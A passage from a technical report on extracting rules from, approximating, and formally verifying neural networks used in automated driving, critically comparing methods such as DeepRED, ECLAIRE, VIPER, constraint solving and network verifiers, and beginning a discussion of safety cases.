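The engineer in this example used only the network's answers. The alternative is to derive rules from the activations inside the network, layer by layer. Zilke's algorithm DeepRED does this in four steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations of every layer.
2. Train a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if neuron 3 exceeds 0.5 and neuron 7 is below 0.2, brake".
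3. For each condition in these rules, train another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. Repeat this until all conditions concern the network's inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into each other, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

The substitution step can produce too many rules for DeepRED to handle. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in ten ways in the layer below, the rule becomes $10^3=1{,}000$ rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. Zilke tested DeepRED on five small networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 GB of memory. Around 46% of the 141 runs exceeded one of these limits.

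Using a network's internal activations can still help when its outputs alone are hard to learn from. One of Zilke's networks computes whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs did no better than guessing on new inputs, because no single input helps predict the output on its own. Given enough examples, DeepRED recovered the function exactly, although the result has 128 rules with eight conditions each.

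*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids the explosion in the number of rules. ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's final output directly from each hidden layer. It then treats the whole "if" part of each rule as one yes-or-no question and trains a tree to answer it from the network's inputs. If the tree gives ten ways for a rule's three conditions to hold together, that rule becomes 10 rules instead of 1,000. The running time therefore grows polynomially with the number of examples and layers, whereas DeepRED's grows exponentially.

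The table compares both algorithms with a tree-based rule learner that uses only the network's outputs. Each cell gives the average fidelity and the average number of rules. The DeepRED column shows results for an improved version with a newer tree learner.

| Task | Answers only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "either but not both" task | 53.0%, 1 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 |
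| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

ECLAIRE clearly beats DeepRED. Outside the artificial task, its advantage over the simple method is much less clear, because it gains at most two percentage points and needs two to ten times as many rules. It does worse than the simple method on letters, although a variant that also learns rules directly from the inputs reached 64.7%. None of these tasks involves driving, but the results suggest that an engineer should try the simple method first.

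ECLAIRE's rules are also harder to interpret than they look, because a majority vote decides the output when several rules apply to the same input. An engineer who finds a dangerous rule can't conclude that the rule set would ever act on it, and can't rely on a reassuring rule either, because other rules may outvote it.

### Why exact extraction stops at small networks

Both algorithms learn from examples, so their rules can be wrong for inputs that fall between those examples. Validity interval analysis, which Sebastian Thrun introduced in 1993, is designed to extract rules that provably match the network. As Zilke describes it, the method starts from one example and widens the permitted range of one randomly chosen input. It then checks whether the network must give the same output everywhere in the enlarged region. If so, it keeps the new range; otherwise, it restores the old one. The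 final region is a box, which translates into a rule such as "if the gap is between 5 and 10 m and the closing speed is between 4 and 8 m/s, brake".

This becomes impractical because the check works with a separate range for each neuron and ignores dependencies between neurons in the same layer. For instance, it has to allow for two neurons being active together even if they never are. This makes the estimated ranges too wide, and the error grows from layer to layer. In a deep network, the check can therefore fail for boxes in which the answer never changes, and only very small boxes pass.

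The other problem is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a method divides the range of each input into ten parts, two inputs give 100 boxes and 20 inputs give $10^{20}$. Larger boxes can cover regions where the answer is constant, but the boxes have to be small along a sloping boundary like the one in the braking example.

### Why rules over pixels are unreadable

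Zilke also extracted rules for a single digit's output from a network that recognises handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. DeepRED's most faithful rules matched this output 94% of the time and contained 120,426 conditions. Another run produced 275,104 rules, so many that the program could not finish computing their fidelity within the 24-hour limit.

A tree trained on the network's answers reached the same 94% fidelity with only eight conditions. This is weak evidence for short rules, because about nine images in ten show some other digit, so a rule that always answered "no" would already have a fidelity of about 90%. Eight pixels cannot describe the shape of a digit, and most of the agreement comes from the images that don't contain it.

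Even a short rule over pixels would be little use to a safety engineer, because a condition such as "pixel 312 is darker than 0.4" has no meaning by itself, and moving the digit slightly to the left changes which pixels matter. A car's camera image has far more pixels than the digit image, and pedestrians vary in position, size and clothing. Rule extraction is therefore mainly useful for prediction and planning functions that receive lists of objects with positions and speeds, or for perception networks once concept models have located named parts such as arms and wheels.

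An end-to-end model takes no such list as input. An engineer could run a separate object detector and train the tree on its results, but the tree and the model would then have different inputs. If they produced different braking decisions for a cyclist, the tree might have copied the policy badly, or the detector might have missed the cyclist.

### Approximating a highway policy with prototypes

*Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization* (Soares, Angelov and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the more detailed attempts at extraction. It uses rules to approximate a network, supplied by Ford, that had learned highway driving by reinforcement learning. The network receives 20 numbers, including the car's position in the road and the positions and velocities of up to six surrounding vehicles. It chooses among eight actions, such as maintaining speed,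 braking hard or changing to the left lane. A simulation provided 256,960 situations together with the network's choices.

Soares and colleagues built their rules around prototypes, which are typical situations. They separated the situations by action, rescaled the inputs and processed the situations one at a time. Each situation $x$ has a density

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2/\lVert\sigma\rVert^2},$$

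where $\mu$ is the average situation and $\sigma$ the spread. The density is high for ordinary situations and low for unusual ones. A situation becomes a new prototype if its density is higher or lower than that of every existing prototype, or if it is too far from the nearest one. Otherwise, the nearest prototype moves slightly towards it. The result is one long rule per action: "if the situation resembles prototype 1, or prototype 2, or ..., brake hard". In a new situation, the rule with the closest match decides.

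This produced 4,443 prototypes, too many for anyone to review, so Soares and colleagues merged neighbouring prototypes with the same action into 81 groups, which they call MegaClouds. They could display each group as a range of values for each input or as a drawing of the cars on the road.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers with seven inputs per action. An answer is correct if it matches the network's choice, so the paper's "accuracy" is what this report calls fidelity.

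| Network's action | Situations | 4,443 prototypes | 81 MegaClouds | Ordinary decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 256,960 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Maintain | 217,494 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Brake | 6,033 | 98.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Brake hard | 4,530 | 94.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Change right and brake | 102 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 70.0 |

The overall figures make the rules look more faithful than they are, because the network chose "maintain" in about 85% of situations and a rule that always gave this answer would have a fidelity of 85%. Merging the prototypes lowers fidelity by only one percentage point overall, but by almost 13 points for hard braking. With all 20 inputs, the unmerged rules scored 94.5% overall but got hard braking right only 49.5% of the time. A safety engineer would need the figures for each action, and preferably a separate figure for cases where the rules maintain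 speed and the network brakes. These results may also be somewhat too high if neighbouring moments from the same simulated drive ended up in both the training and test data, because prototypes do well on near copies.

Reducing the inputs from 20 to seven left a gap in the published rule for changing to the left lane while braking. The rule has conditions on the three vehicles ahead and the one directly behind, but none on the vehicle behind in the left lane, which a driver should check before changing lanes. This doesn't show that the network ignores that vehicle. Soares and colleagues removed the inputs with the lowest total density, which measures how an input's values are distributed, not whether the network reacts to it. An engineer could test the network's reaction by placing a fast car behind in the left lane of the simulation and checking whether the network still changes lanes.

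### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

Soares and colleagues compared individual decisions, but a policy makes many decisions in a row. If a tree brakes slightly too late, the car enters a situation that the network would have avoided and that the training data may not cover. The tree's next decision is then also more likely to be wrong.

An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the student drive and asking the teacher what it would have done. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, combined this idea with a measure of how much each decision matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

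1. The network controls the car in a simulator, and VIPER records every state and the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the recorded states, choosing important states more often, and trains a decision tree on it.
3. The tree controls the car. For each state it reaches, VIPER records the action the network would have taken and adds this to the data.
4. VIPER repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

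The importance of a state comes from the network's estimates of future reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network's policy from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the reward to expect from the network's own choice. The weight of the state is

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst possible action. In the braking example, let a crash cost 100 points and braking cost one. With a closing speed of 9 m/s and a gap of 20 m, the network brakes, so $V=-1$. Failing to brake leads to a crash, so the lowest $Q$ is $-100$ and the weight is 99. At 2 m/s and 12 m, the network doesn't brake and loses nothing, while braking would cost one point, so the weight is 1. VIPER draws the first state 99 times as often.

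With these weights, the tree learner might produce a simpler tree, with only three leaves, that brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds 10 m/s or the gap is at most 30 m. This tree brakes whenever the network would, but it also brakes in many other situations, so its fidelity is 75%, compared with 87.5% for the earlier tree. VIPER thus looks for a tree that performs well, though that tree may be a poor copy of the network.

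Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER mainly on simple games and control tasks. In Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (decision points and leaves) for a perfect score, while DAGGER's needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAGGER's had 3,459. The network played from the screen image, but the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, so its rules did not have to refer to pixels. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

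For networks that learn a policy without estimating $Q$, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which is a much weaker guide to danger. If the network wrongly assigns almost equal probabilities to two actions, the state would get a low weight, even if one of them caused a crash.

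Bastani and colleagues prove that VIPER loses little performance if the student learns the important states well, but the proof requires a kind of learning algorithm that doesn't exist for decision trees. In a simplified version of Pong, the extracted tree earned a perfect score, yet a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so extraction had introduced the fault. An engineer could have mistaken it for a fault in the network.

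VIPER's trees are not necessarily readable either. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the trees are also larger than their performance requires. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could check, and 769 nodes are acceptable for that purpose.

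### Trees that drive the car

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to automated driving. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, with safety distances built into the training, and then extracted a decision tree from it using a procedure designed to preserve safety. They report that the tree was safer than the network, and they proved that the policy avoids all catastrophic events in a linearized model of the vehicle's motion.

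A tree that is safer than its network must sometimes act differently, so its safety is weak evidence that the network is safe. If the manufacturer installs the tree in the car, its low fidelity in some situations doesn't matter, because the network was only used to train it. If the manufacturer keeps the network because it drives more smoothly or handles more situations, the tree's better safety record is no evidence that the car is safe.

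Installing the tree also has a drawback, which *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes: the extracted policy performs poorly when the tree can't approximate the network well. A policy that suits a large network may be the wrong one for a small tree, as when a tree with only four leaves has to express a three-second rule.

Later work therefore trains the tree itself. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) introduces a tree whose thresholds reinforcement learning can adjust gradually, like the parameters of a network. Each leaf contains a small linear formula instead of a fixed action, which partly avoids the staircase problem. For instance, a leaf could compute the braking force as a weighted sum of gap and closing speed. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) extends the idea to robots and argues that such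 trees are quick to verify. *MAVIPER* (2022) still extracts trees from trained networks but adapts VIPER to several agents acting at once, which is closer to traffic than a single car driving alone.

### Building in readable rules from the start

If the car runs on the readable model itself, engineers don't need to check how well that model copies a neural network. Oliver Gallitz's work on predicting lane changes takes this approach, known as validation by design. In a 2020 paper, Gallitz and colleagues combined several specialised decision trees to predict the direction of a lane change and the time until it happens. The trees use interpretable features learned from the recordings, so an engineer can read the rules directly. Gallitz and colleagues reported that the trees raised fewer false alarms than recurrent and convolutional networks and predicted lane changes about as early.

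As a compromise, De Candido's lane change detector uses neural networks to process the measurements and explicit rules to make the decision. He trained three autoencoders on highD recordings, one on left lane changes, one on right lane changes and one on cars that kept their lane. Each takes one second of data on a car's movement, including its sideways velocity and its distance to the lane markings, and reconstructs that data. As in ThirdEye, a large reconstruction error is a sign of unfamiliar input, in this case a manoeuvre the autoencoder was not trained on.

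Let $\varepsilon_{\text{left}}$, $\varepsilon_{\text{right}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{keep}}$ be the three errors, and let $\delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the change in $\varepsilon_{\text{keep}}$ since the previous time step. The detector reports a left lane change if

$$(\varepsilon_{\text{keep}}\ge\tau_{\text{keep}}\ \text{or}\ \delta_{\text{keep}}\ge\tau_\delta)\ \text{and}\ \varepsilon_{\text{left}}<\tau_{\text{left}}\ \text{and}\ \varepsilon_{\text{right}}\ge\tau_{\text{right}}.$$

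To count as a left lane change, a movement must resemble one, must not resemble a right lane change, and must either be unlike lane keeping or be becoming less like it. The rule for right lane changes mirrors this one, and in all other cases the detector outputs lane keeping. The engineer sets the four thresholds $\tau$.

De Candido compared the detector with three ordinary networks. For left and right lane changes separately, the table gives the accuracy in per cent, the average warning time in seconds and the percentage of detections that were reliable. A detection is reliable if the output doesn't change again before the car crosses the line.

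| Detector | Accuracy | Warning time, left / right | Reliable, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | 99.62 | 3.04 / 3.03 | 99.8 / 99.6 |
| GRU network | 99.58 | 3.04 / 3.03 | 99.3 / 99.6 |
| Convolutional network | 99.68 | 3.04 / 3.04 | 100 / 100 |
| Rules, thresholds from error statistics | 88.98 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 96.4 / 80.1 |
| Rules, thresholds from a search | 94.87 | 2.97 / 2.84 | 95.0 / 90.5 |
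| Rules without the lane-keeping condition | 95.32 | 3.00 / 2.87 | 94.8 / 90.3 |

The better versions lose four to five percentage points of accuracy and so make more than ten times as many errors as the networks, although De Candido calls the loss of performance slight. One in ten right lane changes also lacks a reliable warning, whereas the networks missed at most one in 250.

The rules' warning times look closer to the networks' than they really are because each test recording began only four seconds before the lane change. The detectors needed one second of data, so none could warn much earlier than three seconds in advance, and the networks had reached this limit. In a test with eight-second recordings, the LSTM network warned 3.78 seconds before left changes and 3.53 seconds before right changes, with about 97% reliability. The rules could achieve 3.51 and 3.15 seconds, but only about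 73% of those detections were reliable. With a different threshold, their reliability rose to 94% for left changes and 96% for right changes, but the warnings came later.

An engineer can make this trade-off by changing one number, and can see why a particular warning came late. In one recording of a right lane change, the GRU network predicted the change early, returned to "keep" and then predicted it again, for no visible reason. The rule-based detector gave its warning 4.2 seconds in advance, when the last of its conditions became true.

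However, the explanation only covers the reconstruction errors, so the rule can show that the autoencoder didn't recognize a movement as lane keeping, but not which part of the movement was unusual. De Candido suggests computing a separate error for each measurement, so that the detector could show, for example, that the sideways acceleration was unusual. The autoencoders would still be neural networks that need validation, and a car from the American NGSIM recordings might produce large errors only because traffic there differs from traffic in highD.

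Explicit rules make some mistakes easy to find. De Candido gives the threshold $\tau_\delta$ as $-7.5\cdot10^{-5}$. Because this is negative, the condition $\delta_{\text{keep}}\ge\tau_\delta$ holds even when the lane-keeping error stays constant, and it fails only after a sharp drop. Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the lane-keeping part of the rule is almost always true and hardly affects the decision, which would explain why removing it changed the accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This can be seen by reading the rule, whereas finding such a condition in the LSTM network would have taken a series of experiments.

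## Proving safety properties of extracted rules

An engineer can spot a misplaced minus sign in a rule with four thresholds, but nobody can read thousands of rules and work out how a car that follows them will behave. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, can check such a rule set. A successful check proves that a safety property holds in every situation in the model, including those that no test drive has reached.

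### Driving as a game between the car and the traffic

*Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving* (Beyene and Sahu, 2022) extracts rules from a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and translates them into constrained Horn clauses. These are if-then statements that can contain arithmetic and an unknown condition for a solver to find.

Suppose a car is 60 m behind slower traffic. Its only rule is to brake when the gap $d$ is 15 m or less, and braking immediately stops the gap from shrinking. Until then, the drivers ahead can make the closing speed $v$ anything from 0 to 10 m/s, and it changes once a second (all numbers invented). The solver looks for a condition $I(d)$ such that

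$$\begin{aligned}
d=60&\;\rightarrow\; I(d),\\
I(d)\wedge d>15\wedge 0\le v\le 10&\;\rightarrow\; I(d-v),\\
I(d)&\;\rightarrow\; d>0.
\end{aligned}$$

The condition must hold at the start, still hold after each second without braking, and rule out a crash. The condition $d>5$ meets all three requirements, because a car with a gap above 15 m loses at most 10 m before it can react. The car is therefore safe however long it drives. If the closing speed could reach 20 m/s, the gap could shrink from 60 m to 40, 20 and then 0 m, so no condition could meet all three requirements.

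Beyene and Sahu treat driving as a game of this kind. One player is the car, which moves at the speed that the extracted rules give. The other is the traffic, whose vehicles can move anywhere within 5 units along each axis at each step. The rules depend on the car's position, speed and direction and on the vehicles up to four metres in front of it. If the model's units are metres, a vehicle outside that four-metre range could reach the car in the next step.

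The safety condition has two parts. The angle at which the car and another vehicle are heading towards each other must be at least 60 degrees, and it must not be 15 degrees or less while the vehicle is close enough for the car to reach it in the next step. As printed, the second part is redundant, because an angle of at least 60 degrees is always above 15, so the distance has no effect. If the "and" between the two parts is a misprint for "or", the 60-degree limit is redundant instead.

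The table gives the results for the four scenarios.

| Scenario | Rules | Conditions per rule | Verdict | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight driving | 2,065 | 14.5 | unsat | 123 s |
| One turn | 1,382 | 13.8 | sat | 574 s |
| Several turns | 12,414 | 20.5 | unsat | 730 s |
| Several turns, with traffic | 5,661 | 17.4 | sat | 2,575 s |

The short paper doesn't explain what each verdict means for safety. For Horn clauses, "sat" normally means the solver has found a condition like $d>5$, so the car is safe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the opposite convention for tools that check networks. These tools search for a violation, so "unsat" means the property holds.

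The solving times fit the Horn-clause reading slightly better, because finding one crash is often quicker than ruling out all of them. The two "sat" runs took over 0.4 seconds per rule, and the two "unsat" runs took about 0.06. But four runs are little evidence, and this reading would mean that the agent is safe in traffic and unsafe on a straight road.

Neither reading explains the whole table. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2019) uses the same four scenarios, and only the last one includes traffic. Without other vehicles, collision avoidance should hold in the first three, yet the verdicts for those three differ. The formal model may have contained vehicles that the simulation did not. The experiment shows that a solver can handle 12,414 rules in about twelve minutes, but it doesn't establish whether the agent avoids collisions.

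### How often the network may depart from the rules

A proof about the rules applies to the network only where the two agree, and here they don't have the same inputs. Beyene and Sahu describe an agent that sees the road through a front camera, but they restricted the rules to positions, speeds and directions. If the same vehicles stand in the same places in sunshine and in fog, the rules must give the same speed for both scenes, but the network might not. The rules also have no input for a red light or a pedestrian, and adding more rules of the same kind can't fix either problem.

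The agent may not have used a camera. Beyene and Sahu also write that they ran a "privileged agent", and their description of the network matches the teacher in Chen and colleagues' work. That teacher receives an exact map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and a second network learns to imitate it from camera images. If the rules came from the teacher, they approximate the teacher and not the second network, which is the one that would drive a real car.

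Beyene and Sahu don't report the fidelity of their rules. Suppose an engineer measures it and finds that the rules and the network agree on all of $n$ independent samples. If they really disagree at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Keeping only the rates for which this probability is at least 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

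For 10,000 samples, the limit is about 0.03%. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so this allows about eleven disagreements an hour. Lowering the limit to one an hour would take 108,000 samples, and one in a million hours would take 108 billion. Rules extracted from a network rarely agree with it perfectly. The 81 MegaClouds of Soares and colleagues have a fidelity of 97.9%, so at ten decisions a second they would disagree with the Ford network about 750 times an hour.

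Most disagreements are probably harmless, for example when the rules give 8.0 m/s and the network 8.1. An engineer could count only the dangerous ones, such as cases where the rules output braking and the network doesn't, and apply the same formula. However, disagreements tend to come in runs, because successive camera images are almost identical. Eleven in a row last a little over a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 m in that time.

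For the same reason, an engineer can't take all 10,000 samples from a single drive. At ten images a second, they would cover only 17 minutes, and most would be nearly identical. The formula assumes independent samples, which in practice means taking them from many separate drives.

Even independent samples may differ from the states the car meets on the road. Recordings from one city or season miss conditions found in others, and a simulator that places vehicles at random produces situations that are rare in real traffic. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every 100,000 moments, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random moments contain no such case. These gaps matter especially for a game-based proof, because the traffic player can choose the most dangerous move at every step. The proof therefore depends on the rules matching the network in rare, hostile situations,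 for which there is the least data.

### Searching for disagreements

When the solver finds a state from which the rules cause a crash, the engineer can run the network from that state. If the network also crashes, it has the fault regardless of how faithful the rules are. If the network doesn't crash, extraction introduced the fault, as happened in Bastani and colleagues' work on a simplified Pong game. Random sampling is a slower way to find such mismatches. The engineer can then add the state to the training data and extract the rules again.

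A verdict of "safe" is harder to use because it gives the engineer no state to try. The engineer has to search for disagreements separately, for example by moving the vehicles in a simulator step by step in whichever direction increases the difference between the two speeds. Each disagreement improves the next set of rules, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

For a small network, a verifier can provide that proof. One benchmark in the competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses linear formulas to approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. For each region of inputs, the verifier has to prove that

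$$Ax+b+\ell\;\le\; f(x)\;\le\; Ax+b+u,$$

where $f$ is the network, $Ax+b$ is the formula, and $\ell$ and $u$ are the permitted errors below and above it. If this holds in every region, a safety proof about the formulas also covers the network, provided that the proof allows for those errors.

The aircraft's network takes images as input, which would normally cause the same mismatch as in CARLA. The benchmark avoids this by placing an image generator in front of the network. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The formulas can use these same inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

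Installing the rules in the car, as with the decision tree of Schmidt and colleagues, would avoid the fidelity problem. But rules that need the positions of other vehicles still depend on a perception network, so a proof about them must also account for errors in its position estimates.

### Allowing for perception errors

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) work out how large such errors may be. They study a simulated electric car that stays in its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The software uses these markings to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. An ordinary controller then computes the steering.

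Hsieh and colleagues divided the possible distances and angles into cells. For each cell $i$, they required LaneNet's estimate $z$ to lie within a radius $r_i$ of a point that depends on the true values $z^*$:

$$\lVert z-(A_i z^*+b_i)\rVert\le r_i.$$

The matrix $A_i$ and the vector $b_i$ describe LaneNet's systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left near the right-hand edge. Hsieh and colleagues fitted them to at least 300 images per cell. They used an optimiser to find $r_i$ rather than fitting it to LaneNet. It is how far the estimate can stray before one step of steering could increase the car's tracking error, which combines distance and angle.

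CBMC, a program that checks C code, then confirmed that the controller meets this requirement for every estimate within the radius. This proves that the tracking error never grows as long as LaneNet's estimates stay within the limits. Unlike extracted rules, which must reproduce an output, the limits allow a range of outputs, so small differences between images no longer invalidate the proof.

Hsieh and colleagues measured how often LaneNet meets the condition on straight simulated roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, into 160 cells, more than 90% of the estimates in several cells were within the limits. Testing only on two-lane roads improved the results, because LaneNet's errors varied less there.

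The results were poor where the tracking error was close to zero, including when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. Almost any wrong estimate then makes the error grow, so the permitted radius shrinks to nearly zero. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because a car in the middle of its lane is safe. That is reasonable, but it means the proof guarantees very little in the state where a car spends most of its time. A requirement that let the error grow to, for example, 20 cm before the controller had to reduce it would suit these cells better.

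Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share of estimates within the limits as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions and angles evenly, but a real car doesn't encounter them evenly. The proof doesn't cover estimates outside the limits, though these aren't necessarily dangerous. At ten estimates a second, a 90% share would leave one uncovered estimate every second.

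*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets such limits with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. In its basic form, the technique sorts the errors on $n$ examples not used in training and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest as the limit. With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.01$, this is the 990th. A new error from the same source then stays within the limit with at least 99% probability. At ten estimates a second, that would still allow about 360 exceptions an hour, and the guarantee no longer holds if the road differs from the examples.

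Statistics are unnecessary if a program can calculate every image the camera might take. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues do this for synthetic 3D scenes. Their method computes one "interval image" that represents all the images from a region of camera positions, then analyses the network on that set. The proof holds only for the scene as modelled, so the model must include every shadow and worn lane marking that could matter.

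### Verifying the network directly

Extracted rules are not needed as a stand-in for the network if a verifier can check the network itself. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) did this in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* for a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. The network's 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. They required that the network never suggest a high sideways velocity to the left when there is a vehicle on the left.

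Their method turns the network into constraints for an optimiser. A typical neuron computes $y=\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum that lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The standard way to express this uses a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

These constraints force $y=z$ if $a=1$ and $y=0$ if $a=0$. The optimiser then searches for the inputs that give the highest leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. The result is exact, but each neuron can double the number of cases to check.

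| Network | Highest leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 10 neurons | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
| 4 layers of 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 layers of 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 layers of 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
| 4 layers of 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 layers of 60 | not found | time-out |

All the networks had learned from the same data, which Cheng and colleagues had checked for examples of the forbidden manoeuvre. If the limit were 1 m/s, two networks would pass and three would fail. Each new version of a network therefore needs its own proof. For the largest network, the optimiser could still prove in about three hours that the sideways velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. This bound is of little practical use, because a car moving sideways at that speed crosses a lane in just over a second.

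Verifiers have become much faster since Beyene and Sahu justified their use of rules partly by noting that a network with 300 neurons could take 50,000 seconds to verify. The 2025 competition included 186 problems on aircraft collision avoidance networks of that size and allowed 116 seconds for each. For a planner with a few hundred neurons and a list of objects as input, it now makes sense to try direct verification before extracting rules. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, for example, applied the verifier Marabou directly to a parking agent in three critical CARLA scenarios.

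These tools check single decisions, but safety also depends on how the car moves afterwards. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools that analyse a network together with equations of motion. In the driving example, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the distance to a car ahead that suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds, with computing times between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The proof covers only a narrow range of starting speeds, and no network in the comparison has more than a thousand neurons.

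*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) removed the time limit. It proved that a simulated motorway car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars, however long the trip. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) introduced a related method that splits such a proof into two parts. In the earlier example with the 60 m gap, an engineer would first prove that any controller is safe if it brakes whenever the gap is 15 m or less. A verifier would then only have to show that the network brakes for every such input. Because experts write the rule, nobody needs to extract one from the network.

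For networks that take camera images, it is hard to state what the verifier should prove. In the competition's traffic sign problems, the verifier checks whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. Fog changes many pixels by a large amount, but in a coordinated way, so a limit wide enough to include fog would also include countless images that no camera could take. The competition also has an object detection problem, which uses a cut-down detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

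Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe fog, night and low sun with a single number instead. They rendered each of 133 positions along a simulated city road in clear weather and again in, say, fog, and blended the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{fog}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

A verifier then calculated a range that contains the steering for every strength $s$. Like the validity interval analysis in rule extraction, this method can overestimate the range but never underestimate it. Ghalan and colleagues kept the estimates tight by dividing the strengths into 16 pieces. They also verified the network that actually drove, a small one trained to imitate a larger one.

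At the test speed of 32 km/h, a steering error of 0.84 degrees takes the car out of its lane if it lasts 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues certified a network if the weather could never shift its steering by more than 0.84 degrees, averaged over the whole lap. On a simulated motorway, all six verdicts matched what happened when the networks drove. This match is weaker evidence because they had derived the 1.85 seconds from those same drives, although the verdicts also held for a range of other values.

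On the city road, four of six verdicts matched. The other two were errors on the safe side, in which the network stayed in its lane but failed certification because the proof also covered fog or darkness that changes strength from one position to the next.

One of the matches is more worrying. A network trained only in clear weather left its lane on every lap in low sun, and the verifier correctly did not certify it. But this was because the steering shift at 60% strength was 1.87 times the limit. At full strength, the condition the car drove in, the average shift was only 0.37 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure found by the proof between the test cases, but the criterion would have missed the failure that occurred at full strength.

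The cause is probably the averaging over a whole lap, which can hide a large error on one bend and lets errors to the left and right cancel out. Averaging over every stretch of 1.85 seconds instead would catch such errors. The verifier would then need images from more positions, because the car took 1.6 seconds to travel between the existing ones.

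## Using the results as evidence in a safety case

A heatmap, an extracted rule or a verifier's certificate supports a narrow statement about one network. A safety case links many such statements to the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes an international standard that defines such a case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact". An outside assessor should therefore be able to follow each step of the argument and check the evidence for it.

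### Goals, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a convention called goal structuring notation. The top of the tree is a goal, which is a claim such as "the car does not hit pedestrians on city streets". A strategy explains how the engineers divide this goal into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard. They keep dividing until evidence, such as a test report or a proof, can directly support each of the smallest goals. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete argument of this kind for the learned part of an emergency braking system that reacts to pedestrians.

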